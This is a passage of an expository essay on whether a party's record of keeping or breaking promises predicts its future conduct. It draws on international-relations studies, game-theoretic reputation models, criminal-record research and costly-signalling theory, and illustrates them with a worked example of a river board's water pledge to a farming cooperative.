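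The pattern suggests that observers treat the record as an analogy and trust it less the more the new case differs from the old one. States that only watched a retreat reacted to it, but less than the state that had benefited from it. A retreat over territory was followed by many more challenges over territory, while a retreat over another matter may have had no effect on such challenges. The fifteenfold figure probably overstates how much observers learn, because a border quarrel often outlasts one state's retreat and some of the new challenges may continue the old dispute.

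Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that a state's record of backing down still mattered under a new leader. They could not statistically distinguish its effect there from its effect in states still led by the person who had backed down. They caution that further research is needed to settle whether reputations belong to leaders or to states. Danielle Lupton's book *Reputation for Resolve* (2020) gives leaders a larger role, drawing on survey experiments and a study of how the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev judged Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy. Debs, Blankenship and colleagues (2023), in *Roundtable Review 14-12*, describe her evidence that Khrushchev judged the two men differently and that a new leader's own conduct matters a great deal whatever the predecessor's reputation. Lupton also found that a state's existing reputation affects how others see its leader, so a new leader may inherit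 part of the record and still be able to change it.

### The sceptics' answer

Pfundstein Chamberlain objected that Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo had not measured reputation. They define it as what others believe about a state's willingness to risk war, but their data contain only the outcomes of disputes. In her view, they have shown only that states that tend to win their disputes get into fewer of them afterwards. To treat this as evidence about reputation, one would have to assume that every government drew the same lesson from each dispute and applied it in the same way for years, but governments often disagree even about who won.

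She also distinguishes three things that scholars call resolve: willingness to start military action, willingness to bear the costs of a war, and willingness to use violence against the opponent. The United States could have a strong record of launching air strikes without convincing anyone that it would accept a long ground war. She argues that this is why Saddam resisted even though he believed the threat.

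Her point about measurement is fair, because the 2015 study infers beliefs from what challengers did. But her description of the data as a measure of performance in war fits the scores for victory better than it fits the main result. That result concerns states that gave way without using force, so it can't simply reflect how well they fight. A hidden weakness could still explain it. A government in domestic turmoil that the figures for military and economic power don't capture may yield one year and attract a challenge the next, even if nobody draws a lesson from the retreat.

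The two sides now disagree less than their titles suggest. In a book passage quoted by Dartmouth (2014), Press limits his claim about power and interests to credibility "at least during crises", so reputation could still matter beforehand. Pfundstein Chamberlain accepts that a state's general record probably influences how others assess its threats and promises, and that few would take seriously a state that never followed through on anything. She rejects the narrower idea that a state must carry out each current commitment for its future threats to work.

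Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo concede that power and interests are important in crises, and that their results don't support the strong version of Schelling's theory, in which conduct anywhere affects credibility everywhere. In their 2016 article they add that policymakers may sometimes overestimate the importance of reputation, and that protecting it would not now justify losses anywhere near the scale of the Korean War.

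In *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler (2020) saw recent books as an important step towards consensus that reputation matters. Yarhi-Milo was not a neutral judge of that, and three years later Alexandre Debs, introducing the roundtable on Lupton's book, still called the debate unresolved.

### Resolve and reliability

Nearly all this evidence is about a *reputation for resolve*, which is others' belief that a party will fight or stand firm when challenged. A pledge depends on a *reputation for reliability*, which is others' belief that a party will keep its agreements. A party can have one without the other, as the board did when it kept its gate shut in the dry summer despite the farmers' protests and looked very resolute but unreliable.

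The figures for resolve therefore don't apply to promises. A party that has yielded faces twice the risk of being challenged, but that doesn't measure how much more likely a party that has broken its word once is to break it again. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo leave open how far reputations for honesty and reliability extend from one setting to another, and Jervis and colleagues complain that the field has focused on resolve at the expense of other kinds of reputation.

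Mercer's theory holds that retreats do no lasting damage to a reputation, but it implies that broken promises do, whether or not the counterpart deserves it. An adversary's retreat is welcome to its opponent, while a breach is unwelcome to whoever was relying on the promise. If people blame character for what they dislike, the cooperative will blame the board's character for the breach in the dry summer and credit the rain for the summers when the board kept its word.

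Research on alliances bears more directly on reliability than research on crises does. In *The Costs of Reneging*, Gibler (2008) examined how states acted when they had an opportunity to uphold an earlier alliance commitment. He found that the resulting reputations affected both whether states formed alliances and how they behaved in disputes.

In *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation*, Crescenzi, Kathman and colleagues (2012) modeled and measured states' histories as allies. They argue that governments weigh a potential ally's reputation along with more immediate concerns. On this view, past conduct and present interests can both matter. A government might accept an ally with a poor record because it urgently needs help, but still prefer a more reliable one if it had the choice.

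A state that breaks an alliance can still form new ones later. *Previous commitments & future promises*, a conference paper, interprets Gibler's result as a finding about leaders, who are less likely to form new alliances during their tenure if they have violated earlier ones. It then examines whether the states themselves can ally again, comparing which combinations of conditions go with which outcomes across 60 states whose alliances had ended before 1950. The results suggest that other states forgive those that broke an agreement because of constraints outside their control, much as LeVeck and Narang found for violations in hard times. Prospective allies can also protect themselves without refusing an alliance outright. Narang and LeVeck found that unreliable states more often end up in alliances with many members, where each partner depends on them less.

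If a reputation for reliability belongs to leaders, the cooperative could treat a newly elected board more generously than Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's result for resolve would suggest. But Gibler's finding doesn't show that a successor starts with a clean record, because others may hold a breach against both the leader who broke the commitment and the state.

### Whether the record improves predictions

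An assessor should separate the question of whether observers use the record from the question of whether using it would improve their predictions. The debate conflates the two.

Argentina's leaders misjudged Britain in 1982 by relying on its past conduct. Britain had negotiated over other colonies, but it did not regard the Falklands as one and sent a task force. Saddam Hussein made a similar mistake about the United States. According to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, he drew on the American departure from Lebanon after the killing of marines in 1983, the decision not to march on Baghdad in 1991 and the withdrawal from Somalia in 1993. He concluded that the United States would not accept the casualties needed to remove him, but it removed him in 2003.

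In the Berlin and Cuba crises, by contrast, officials ignored the Soviet record, but it would have predicted well, since on Press's account the Soviets kept backing down. This doesn't mean the officials decided badly. With nuclear war as the possible loss, even a small chance that the threat was real justified taking it seriously, and the Soviets might not have backed down if their opponents had ignored the threat.

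Three well-known cases can't settle how useful the record is in general, and the statistical studies mostly don't address it. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo show that states which yield attract more challenges, not that they yield again when challenged. Gibler studied the consequences of a reputation, not whether it correctly predicted the next breach. Governments have strong reasons to predict well, so their use of the record is some evidence that it helps, but whole governments can share a mistake. Leeds's finding that alliance violations follow changes in a state's power or institutions supports paying close attention to present circumstances, but it leaves open whether the record adds anything once an assessor knows them.

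Bayes' rule shows what would have to be true for the record to add something. Keep K and B for the board's keeping or breaking the pledge, and let I stand for everything the cooperative knows about the board's present interests, and R for its record. Then

P(K given I and R) / P(B given I and R) = [P(K given I) / P(B given I)] × [P(R given K and I) / P(R given B and I)].

If only present interests matter and the cooperative knows them fully, the last ratio is always 1 and the record doesn't affect the prediction. But the cooperative rarely knows them fully.

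Suppose forecasters expect another dry summer, and the cooperative can't tell whether the upper valley's crops need a lot of river water in August or only a little. It considers the two equally likely. A board with heavy needs would release the promised water in 10 percent of dry summers, and a board with light needs would release it in 70 percent. If the cooperative ignored the record, it would put the chance of a release at 40 percent.

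It then considers the breach in the last dry summer. If the valley's needs have stayed the same, the chance of that breach was 0.9 with heavy needs and 0.3 with light ones. The probability of heavy needs therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75, and the chance of a release falls to 0.25. Although only interests matter in this example, the record improves the prediction because it is evidence of those interests.

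Now suppose the cooperative pays for a survey of the upper valley's fields and learns that their needs are light. The chance of a release is then 0.70, whether or not the cooperative remembers the breach.

That conclusion holds only if all boards with the same needs behave alike. Suppose half of the boards with light needs are opportunists, which release the water in 50 percent of dry summers, and the other half are more honest and release it in 90 percent. The average is still 70 percent. An opportunist had a 50 percent chance of withholding water in the last dry summer and an honest board only 10 percent, so after the breach this board is five times as likely to be an opportunist as to be honest. The chance that it releases the water falls to 57 percent. Even after a perfect survey, the value of the record depends on how much boards with the same needs differ in honesty.

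## How long an old breach should count

When the cooperative counted the board's thirteen promises, it gave one from twelve years ago the same weight as one from last summer. Equal weights are right if the board's type never changes, because multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratios gives the same result in any order. An old breach deserves less weight only if whatever it revealed may have changed since.

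### When type never changes

Game theorists first modelled reputation by assuming that a player's type never changes. In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, studied a chain store that faces a fixed number of possible competitors, one after another. If everybody knows that the store cares only about profit, it has no reason to fight the last competitor. Fighting the one before would then deter nobody, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier competitor. This result is puzzling because it seems obvious that the store should fight the early ones at a loss to scare off the rest. The four economists resolved the puzzle by assuming that competitors see a small chance that the store is of a type that always fights. An ordinary store then profits from fighting early on, because competitors may take it for that type.

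*Public trust and government betrayal* (Phelan, 2006) applies the idea to promises. Households decide whether to produce goods, and the government then either taxes those goods at the expected rate or confiscates them all. A trustworthy government always keeps to the expected rate, while an opportunist does whatever benefits it most. On the river, each farmer would decide in spring whether to pay the board and plant rice, and the board would decide in August whether to release the water.

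If type is fixed, a single breach exposes the board for good, because a trustworthy board never breaks its word in this model. The breach has a likelihood ratio of zero, so the odds that the board is trustworthy fall to zero, and later good conduct can't raise them. The farmers plant barley every year after that. An opportunist that values the future enough will therefore keep its word every year. Suppose it earns 0.5 a year by keeping its word or 1 once by breaking it, and values each year at 90 percent of the one before. Keeping its word forever is then worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, five times the gain from the breach.

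This harsh result depends on some boards never breaking a promise. *Trust and betrayals* (Pei, 2021) drops that assumption. Every seller in its model gains from cheating, though some gain more than others, and buyers trust a seller only if the probability of good service reaches the trust threshold. Sellers' types still never change, but one breach is no longer conclusive because even the better type sometimes cheats. Pei constructs an equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour from which nobody gains by departing alone) in which a seller's reputation falls when it cheats and recovers when it serves buyers well. The sellers with most to gain from cheating run their reputation down and rebuild it repeatedly.

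### Breaches that nobody can prove

The fixed-type argument also assumes that everyone sees every breach, but the cooperative sees only the river, which can run low for other reasons. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, study a long-lived party that deals with a series of short-lived ones, who see only noisy signals like this. The long-lived party is either committed to one way of acting or free to do whatever serves its interest. If the committed way of acting would not be in the free type's interest in a single round, the others will almost surely learn eventually which type they face, so an opportunist can't keep its reputation for ever.

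If an opportunistic board always behaved exactly like a trustworthy one, observers could learn nothing about the board's type from the river's level, so a low river could not damage its reputation. The board would then have no reason to keep releasing water. It must therefore cheat some of the time, and over many summers observers can infer its type from the river's level.

A good reputation makes this worse. Suppose the river runs low in 10 percent of summers under a trustworthy board and in 35 percent under an opportunist that cheats now and then. If the cooperative thinks the two equally likely, one low summer cuts the probability that the board is trustworthy from 0.50 to 0.22. If the probability starts at 0.99, it falls only to 0.97. Each small breach does little damage to an excellent reputation, but the damage accumulates. If the board is in fact an opportunist, odds of 99 to 1 in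 its favor would take about twenty summers on average to fall to even.

The result concerns the long run and gives no date by which a party's type must become known. It also doesn't apply where keeping one's word is in a party's interest in every round. Cripps and colleagues accept an earlier finding that a patient party can benefit from its reputation at first. They conclude that a model of lasting reputations needs a way to keep renewing the uncertainty about types. Phelan's model does this by letting types change.

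### A counterpart that can change unseen

Each year in Phelan's full model, an opportunist gives way to a trustworthy government with probability e, and a trustworthy government gives way to an opportunist with probability d. On the river, this might happen when one faction on the board quietly takes control from another. The farmers can't see the change, so they can only estimate m, the probability that the board is now trustworthy.

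A breach proves that the board was an opportunist that summer. By the next spring it has had one chance to change, so m falls to e, however high it was before.

A clean year raises m in two steps. Write s for the probability that an opportunist breaks its word that year. Bayes' rule first gives

m / [m + (1 − m)(1 − s)],

where the denominator is the overall probability of a clean year. The farmers then allow for an unseen change. A trustworthy board stays so with probability 1 − d, and an opportunist becomes trustworthy with probability e.

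To complete the calculation, the farmers need a value for s. A farmer will plant rice only if the probability of getting the water is at least m*, the trust threshold. While m is below m*, an opportunist in Phelan's equilibrium breaks its word just often enough to leave farmers indifferent between rice and barley. The overall probability of a clean year is then exactly m*, so the first step gives m/m*. The second step gives (1 − d)(m/m*) + e(1 − m/m*), which simplifies to

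new m = m(1 − e − d)/m* + e.

If the rates of change e and d are both 0.05 (a value invented for illustration) and m* is the cooperative's threshold of 0.8, then each clean year multiplies m by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and adds 0.05.

| Clean years since the breach | Probability that the board is trustworthy (m) | Chance that an opportunist breaks its word this year | Overall chance of a breach this year |
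|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The probability m that the board is trustworthy passes 0.8 only after the ninth clean year. The probability that the board will keep its word can be much higher than m, because an opportunist usually behaves well while it is rebuilding its reputation. In the first year after a breach, the farmers are 95 percent sure that they face an opportunist, yet they have an 80 percent chance of getting the water. Once m exceeds 0.8, planting rice is worthwhile even if every opportunist is certain to cheat.

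The nine-year figure depends heavily on the assumed rates. If only one opportunist in a hundred reformed each year, the climb would take sixteen clean years. Higher stakes also lengthen the climb, to seventeen years with a threshold of 0.9. This is partly because farmers who have more to lose will trust an opportunist only if it cheats less often, and a clean year is then weaker evidence of which type it is.

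### Why an opportunist waits

An opportunist in Phelan's equilibrium cheats unpredictably until it has rebuilt its reputation. If farmers expected it always to cheat or never to cheat, it would gain by doing the opposite. Suppose opportunists always cheated. Right after a breach, nobody would plant rice, so the board would have nothing to take and would give up nothing by keeping its word. After one year of doing so, it would pass for a trustworthy board, and m would jump to 0.95. If opportunists never cheated, farmers would go on trusting a board that had just broken its word, so cheating would carry no penalty.

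Meanwhile, more farmers plant rice with each clean year. The payoffs are again 0.5 if the board keeps its word and 1 if it breaches. If the board values next year at 90 percent of this one, after allowing for the chance that a trustworthy board replaces it, then 45 percent of farmers plant rice in the first year after a breach, 69 percent in the second and 83 percent in the third. The gain from cheating grows with the amount of rice planted. The board's reward for keeping its word is that more farmers will plant next year. After nine clean years all of them already do, so an opportunist has nothing more to gain by waiting and cheats at once.

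Good conduct on probation is therefore weak evidence at the start. The first clean year multiplies the odds that the board is trustworthy by only 1.27, while the ninth multiplies them by 5.4, because by then an opportunist would probably have cheated. An assessor who tests a counterpart with very small promises and then suddenly relies on it for everything has mostly collected weak evidence. After nine years the farmers still have good reason to plant, since the chance of a breach is only 10 percent, but a breach would ruin every field in the valley.

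Phelan thinks this roughly matches what governments do. Countries that often break their promises also go through long stable periods, and lenders and investors come back only gradually after a betrayal. He offers these as loose resemblances and doesn't test them. He also concedes that real trust sometimes falls before any breach, and suggests that people would trust a government less as a fiscal crisis approached. The farmers would presumably also lose trust if they heard a dry forecast, however many years had passed without a breach.

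The betrayal at the end of probation also depends on the assumption that both sides respond only to the current value of m. Phelan describes another equilibrium that drops this assumption. With the values assumed here, the farmers refuse to deal with the board for eight years after a breach, whatever it does in that time, and then trust it completely. A further breach restarts the eight years. Dealing honestly forever is worth 5 to an opportunist. Cheating is worth 1 now plus full trust from the ninth year, worth 0.9⁹ × 5 = 1.94 today, or 2.94 in total, so the opportunist keeps its word. The refusal deters the board without revealing anything about its type. An assessor therefore can't tell from theory alone whether a counterpart just off probation is about to cheat, because that depends partly on whether the counterpart expects another long refusal if it does.

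### Time without tests

Suppose the farmers plant only barley for nine years after the breach and make no agreements with the board. The board then has no promises to keep or break, so the farmers learn nothing from its conduct and can allow only for unseen change. Each year, m becomes m(1 − e − d) + e. It rises from 0.05 to 0.33 over the nine years, compared with 0.90 after nine years of kept promises. The long-run share of trustworthy boards is e/(e + d), or 0.5. Because m never exceeds that share however long the farmers wait, they will never deal with the board again if they insist on 0.8.

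*Memory and Markets*, by Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, studies markets in which sellers' quality changes over time and buyers leave feedback. When average quality is low, permanent records eventually end all trade, even if buyers start out fully informed. Buyers expect a seller with one bad mark to be worse than average from then on, so nobody will pay enough to cover its costs. Good sellers sometimes turn bad, collect a mark and drop out too. Erasing some past information can keep trade going, because buyers then try sellers they would otherwise avoid. This is an argument for rules that restore an offender's standing for the good of the whole market, though a single buyer choosing a seller today would still like to see the full record.

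### New leaders and old institutions

The farmers don't have to wait years if they can see that the board has changed. An election that replaces its chair is the obvious sign, although Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that a state's record of backing down still counts after a change of leader. How much the record should still count may depend on how much power the old leader had.

Renshon, Dafoe and Huth (2018), in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, tested this idea about reputations for resolve in two survey experiments. In the first, 1,804 American online workers read about a territorial dispute between country A and country B. The researchers randomly varied the balance of power, whether A had stood firm or backed down in earlier crises, whether the same leader was still in charge, and whether A's leader had "complete" or "very little" control over foreign policy.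 Participants then estimated how likely A was to back down this time.

A history of standing firm raised the estimated chance that country A would stand firm from 35 to 80 percent. When leaders had complete control, the country's history shifted estimates by 51 percentage points under the same leader but by only 28 under a new one. That 23-point difference is the part of the reputation that belonged to the leader. It shrank to 16 points when leaders had very little control. In the second experiment, which described a confrontation between the United States and Iran in detail, the leader's part was smaller, at 11 points for a powerful leader and 5 for a weak one.

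Participants thus held most of the record against the country even after its leader had gone. Renshon and colleagues argue that this can be sensible, because inferences are most accurate when they concern whoever makes the decisions. They add that a change of leader matters less when successive leaders are alike, for instance because they come from the same schools or social circles. But the experiments measured what people infer and did not test whether those inferences would have been correct. Participants judged resolve in a written story that told them plainly how much control the leader had.

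On the river, the cooperative should find out who decides whether to open the gate. A new chair changes little if a permanent engineer decides, but if the chair does, the election gives the board's type a visible chance to change. Suppose the cooperative thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the election in effect produced a new board, drawn from a population in which half are trustworthy. Straight after the breach, m would then be 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 instead of 0.05. In Phelan's equilibrium, the board would pass 0.8 after six clean years, three years sooner than without the election.

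### What criminal records show about time

Phelan's rates of change are assumptions, but criminologists have measured how quickly an individual's old offence loses its predictive value. According to *Resetting the Record* (2024), a brief from the American research organisation RAND, the time since a person's last conviction is the most reliable predictor of future behaviour. Yet employers often use a cut-off such as seven years. Blumstein and Nakamura believed such cut-offs had no empirical basis (*Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, 2009). Chase, Bushway and colleagues still describe employers' decisions about criminal records as often inconsistent and opaque (*Safe to Hire*, 2026).

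Blumstein and Nakamura obtained the records of about 88,000 people arrested for the first time in New York State in 1980. For each year afterwards, they calculated the *hazard*, the probability of a new arrest among those who had not been rearrested until then. They compared it with the arrest rate of all New Yorkers of the same age. The table gives the number of years without a new arrest after which the two were equal.

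| First arrest | Aged 16 | Aged 18 | Aged 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 8.5 | 7.7 | 4.4 |
| Burglary | 4.9 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Aggravated assault | 4.9 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

The yearly risk at that point was still about 10 percent. The curves meet partly because the general population includes people with recent arrests, which makes it a lenient standard. People with no arrests had a much lower risk, which former offenders approached but did not reach even after twenty years. Blumstein and Nakamura therefore asked when the gap would be small enough for an employer to accept. An employer who tolerates an extra risk of 5 percentage points, and wants to be statistically confident that the gap is no larger, would wait 4.8 years for people first arrested at 18 for property offences and 8.0 years for those first arrested at that age for violent ones. An employer content with the best estimate would wait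 4.2 and 7.0 years, so some of the delay comes from uncertainty in the data.

In the National Institute of Justice's *'Redemption' in an Era of Widespread Criminal Background Checks* (2009), the same researchers call the results preliminary and note that 1980 was a peak year for crime. Their data also leave out arrests in other states, so the true waiting times are probably longer. Bushway, Vegetabile and colleagues (2022), in *Providing Another Chance*, warn that predictions from such records may reproduce unfair biases in the justice system.

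*Redeemed Compared to Whom?* criticizes the choice of comparison group. Suppose two people, aged 30 and 40, each have one conviction and ten clean years since. If an employer compares each with people of the same age and no record, the 40-year-old has to meet a stricter standard, because crime declines with age. The trust threshold avoids this problem, because the cooperative needs a 0.8 chance of getting its water however reliable the average water board is.

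Among people who stay clean, the average risk of reoffending can fall over time even if no one reforms. Suppose half of a group has a 30 percent risk of reoffending each year, the other half has a 2 percent risk, and neither risk ever changes. The average starts at 16 percent. Among those still clean after five years it is 6 percent, and after ten years 3 percent, because most of the high-risk people have reoffended and left the clean group. People also change, and Blumstein and Nakamura cite evidence that a stable marriage or job predicts giving up crime. Which explanation is right doesn't affect the prediction for someone with ten clean years.

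An employer should use a person's risk at the time of the background check, not at the time of the last offence. Bushway, Vegetabile and colleagues (2022) call this the *reset principle* in *Resetting Recidivism Risk Prediction*. In the two-group example, an employer who used the original 16 percent for someone with ten clean years would overstate the risk more than fivefold.

Certificates and references may be less informative than years without an offence. *Criminal records, positive credentials and recidivism* examined people who were initially barred from a job by a background check and then asked for reconsideration. Recommendations from past employers and completed programmes were associated with a better chance of clearance, but none of the evidence of rehabilitation was associated with less reoffending. Contesting the decision may itself have been a sign of lower risk. Since everyone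 in the sample had done so, their documents may have added little information.

The cooperative can use the same method but should not adopt the same number of years. The New York figures describe large groups of people who had chances to offend throughout, and people can grow up or settle down with a family in ways a water board cannot. For the board, the closest equivalent of a clean year is one in which it kept a promise it had a reason to break.

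### Ageing the board's record

The board kept four of the seven tempting promises, which the cooperative can now weigh by age. With e and d at 0.05, the connection between the board's type in one year and its type in another weakens by a tenth for each year between them. A rough rule is therefore to multiply each promise's weight by 0.9 for every year of its age.

Suppose the dry-summer breach was one year ago, the late release eight years ago and the autumn overuse eleven years ago. The board kept its four promises two, four, five and six years ago. The three breaches have a total weight of 1.64 and the four kept promises 2.59. With the uniform prior, the estimate is (2.59 + 1)/(2.59 + 1.64 + 2) = 0.58, close to the 0.56 from equal weights. The kept promises have lost weight along with the two old breaches, and the most recent entry is a breach. If the dry-summer breach had been ten years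 ago, the estimate would be 0.63.

Giving older entries in the record less weight lets the board recover sooner. If each year from now on the board kept one promise it was tempted to break, it would reach 0.8 after eight years, compared with eleven if all entries were weighted equally.

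## What a new pledge adds

Based on the record, the cooperative estimates a 0.56 probability that the board will keep its pledge, but planting rice makes sense only above 0.8. To reach 0.8, the odds must rise from 1.25 to 4, which requires new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4/1.25, or 3.2.

The board's willingness to sign a new agreement is hardly evidence that it will comply, because it would sign to get the cooperative's money whether it intended to release the water or withhold it. Suppose 98 percent of boards that would honor the pledge are willing to sign, and 95 percent of those that would break it. The ratio is 1.03, and the estimate is still 0.56 after rounding. A written agreement is still useful for settling what would count as a breach.

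### When talk is worth listening to

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. In *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, Trager (2024) notes that between strongly opposed parties, a cheap-talk threat sometimes can't change what the other side believes. A state that would never carry out the threat could make it just as easily.

When two sides' interests partly agree, talk can carry some information, and the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that it can be more precise the closer those interests are. Suppose only the board knows how full the reservoir will be in August, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. The cooperative wants to plant rice on exactly that fraction of its land. The board collects a fee for each rice field, so it wants the cooperative to plant 0.1 more. Each side's loss grows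 with the square of the gap between the fraction planted and the fraction it prefers, so large gaps matter much more than small ones.

The cooperative can't take exact figures at face value, because the board would then always exaggerate a little. It can believe a vaguer message, such as whether the level is above or below 0.3. It plants 0.15, the average of the levels from 0 to 0.3, after hearing "below", and 0.65 after hearing "above". A board that sees a level of exactly 0.3 would like the cooperative to plant 0.4, halfway between the two, so it doesn't care which message it sends. At any lower level it prefers to say "below", and at any higher level "above", so it tells the truth. If the board wanted the cooperative to overplant by 0.25 or more, no message would convey anything.

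The cooperative can therefore learn something when the board admits that the reservoir is low, because the board loses fees by admitting it. The cooperative learns less from a promise to release water, because every board would like the cooperative to believe it, even a board that doesn't plan to keep it.

Talk may also carry weight because the speaker will want to be believed again. Anne Sartori's *The Might of the Pen* (2003) treats international relations as an endlessly repeated game in which states' situations vary from one dispute to the next. In this model, a state with a reputation for honesty can communicate through talk alone. If others catch it bluffing, it is less able to communicate, and less likely to get what it wants, in the near future.

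Suppose again that the board in the river example earns 0.5 a year by keeping its word or 1 by breaking it once, and values each year at 90 percent of the one before. If the cooperative believes the board now but would never believe it again after a lie, the board gains an extra 0.5 this summer by lying and loses future dealings worth 4.5. A board that nobody believes has no future dealings to lose, so its promise is much weaker evidence that it will keep its word.

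A bad record therefore lowers the odds before the board says anything, and also reduces how much a new pledge can raise them. Press's account of the Berlin crises fits this theory poorly, because he found that Soviet threats became more credible after earlier ones had come to nothing. But Soviet military power was growing, and a promise to a wary neighbour may depend more on the speaker's honesty than a threat does.

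### Gestures that a cheat would find too expensive

A party whose promises are not trusted much can take a costly action instead. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when this succeeds. He studied job applicants, who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling, and argued that the cost of the signal replaces that reputation.

In his example, some applicants produce 1 unit of value for an employer and others produce 2. The employer can't tell them apart but can see how much education each has. Getting *y* units of education costs a less productive applicant *y* and a more productive one *y*/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a required level, *y\**, and 1 to everyone else. The less productive applicants won't get the required education if 2 − *y\** is less than 1, which means *y\** is above 1. The more productive ones will if 2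 − *y\**/2 is more than 1, which means *y\** is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly, even if education teaches them nothing useful.

The signal works because it is easier for the better applicants to acquire. If it were equally hard for everyone, all applicants would respond to the wage offer in the same way, and the employer would learn nothing. Spence adds that the same characteristic can be a signal for one type of job and not for another. An expensive signing ceremony would cost an honest board as much as a dishonest one, so it gives little evidence about what the board will do with the water. Cancelling the upper valley's contracts to irrigate in August would be a much greater sacrifice for a board that planned to keep the water than for an honest one.

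The honest party bears the expense of signalling. If half of Spence's applicants are more productive and half are less productive, and nobody can signal, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. With signalling, the less productive get 1 and the more productive end up with less than 1.5 after paying for their education, so both groups are worse off. Similarly, a board that has always meant to keep its word may have to accept a burdensome pledge if nothing easier would remove doubts about it.

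Spence took his distinction between *signals* and *indices* from the political scientist Robert Jervis. For Spence, a signal is a visible characteristic that its owner can alter, such as education, and an index is one the owner can't, such as age. Jervis defined the terms slightly differently. *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* describes his contrast as between signals that an actor can send "on the cheap" and indices that demand too much of the actor, or are too much a part of it, to be sent that way. A deed that demands a lot of the actor can therefore be an index for Jervis but a signal for Spence.

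The area of water-intensive crops in the upper valley is a useful index for the cooperative. Farmers there choose their crops to make a living, without thinking about what the lower valley will infer, and their choices largely determine how tempted the board will be in August. If the board learned that the cooperative was counting maize fields, it might persuade its farmers to plant less maize. The change would be deliberate, but the cooperative would still have reason to feel reassured, because planting less maize would reduce the upper valley's need for water, while a friendlier tone in the board's letters would not.

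### Sunk costs and tied hands

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways for a leader to make a commitment more credible. He can *sink costs* by spending money now, for example on mobilising troops, that he can't recover whatever happens. Or he can *tie hands* by arranging to suffer later if he fails to follow through, usually because voters at home would punish him. Reiter lists other ways states tie their hands, including signing binding alliance treaties and deploying small forces abroad. Real actions often combine the two methods, and Slantchev argues that military moves generally do.

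Giving something up to back a promise makes the promise more believable only if being believed is worth more to a party that will keep its word than to one that won't. Suppose the agreement lasts for one summer, and an honest board gains 0.5 from being believed, while a board that breaks its promise and keeps the water gains 1. The dishonest board could then give the lower valley a larger gift than the honest one could and still gain overall. If the agreement could continue indefinitely, it is worth 5 to an honest board but still only 1 to a board that cheats this August and never gets another agreement. A gift worth 2 would then make sense only for the honest board. The cooperative should therefore be wary of lavish gifts from a board that expects to deal with it only once.

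Tying hands avoids this difficulty because an honest party expects to lose nothing. Suppose the board's chair tells her own voters that she will resign if the water doesn't reach the lower valley. If losing office would hurt her more than cheating could benefit her, the announcement removes her temptation to cheat as well as showing her intentions. She still risks having to resign over a landslide that was not her fault. A chair who doubts that the old sluice gate will open is unlikely to make such an announcement, so making it is also some evidence that she can deliver the water.

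In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands creates a greater risk of war. Fearon found it puzzling that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the models seems plausible but doesn't operate in every real case.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) added two more kinds of cost. *Installment costs* must be paid in the future whatever happens, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. *Reducible costs* are paid now, but the signaller can offset them by following through. For example, during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantánamo. This did little to help win a war, but it would have reduced American losses in one. On the river, the board could drill wells for its own farmers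 in spring. The wells are expensive, but they make it much easier to do without river water in August, and they are worth less to a board that intends to keep the river water.

Quek tested how 1,707 American adults react to each kind of cost. They read about a country that threatens war over territory, then rated how likely it was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). Quek randomly varied the kind of cost and its size, on a scale from 0 to 10.

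| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost (2) | High cost (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Sunk costs and tied hands made the threat more credible when the cost was high, but a low cost was no better than no cost. Quek sees this as support for Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve. Only reducible costs helped even when they were low. The result for installment costs was weaker, and the difference between no cost and a high cost was not statistically significant.

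The ratings may reflect the wording of the descriptions as well as the costs. In the "no cost" column, the country pays nothing and risks nothing in all four versions, yet the average ratings differ by up to 1.34 points, more than the whole effect of a high sunk cost. The experiment also tested threats rather than pledges, and it measured what people believed about an invented country, so it can't show whether those beliefs were right.

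### How much the gesture has to prove

Suppose the board offers to drill the wells before the cooperative has to choose its crop. The cooperative estimates that 80 percent of boards that would keep the pledge would make this offer, since a few honest boards couldn't afford it. It estimates that 20 percent of boards that would break the pledge would also make it, because some want wells anyway. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. The odds therefore rise from 1.25 to 5, a probability of 0.83, and rice is now worth 0.17 units more than barley on average.

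The margin is thin. If 25 percent of the boards that would break the pledge drilled wells, the ratio would be exactly 3.2 and the cooperative would be indifferent. Above 25 percent, it should plant barley. If the cooperative asks for wells and the board declines, the ratio is 0.2/0.8, and the estimate falls to 0.24.

The worse a board's record, the harder its gesture must be for a dishonest board to copy. The last column below assumes that 80 percent of boards that would keep the pledge make the gesture.

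| Estimate from the record | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 0.8 | Largest share of pledge-breaking boards that can make the gesture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.3 | 60% |
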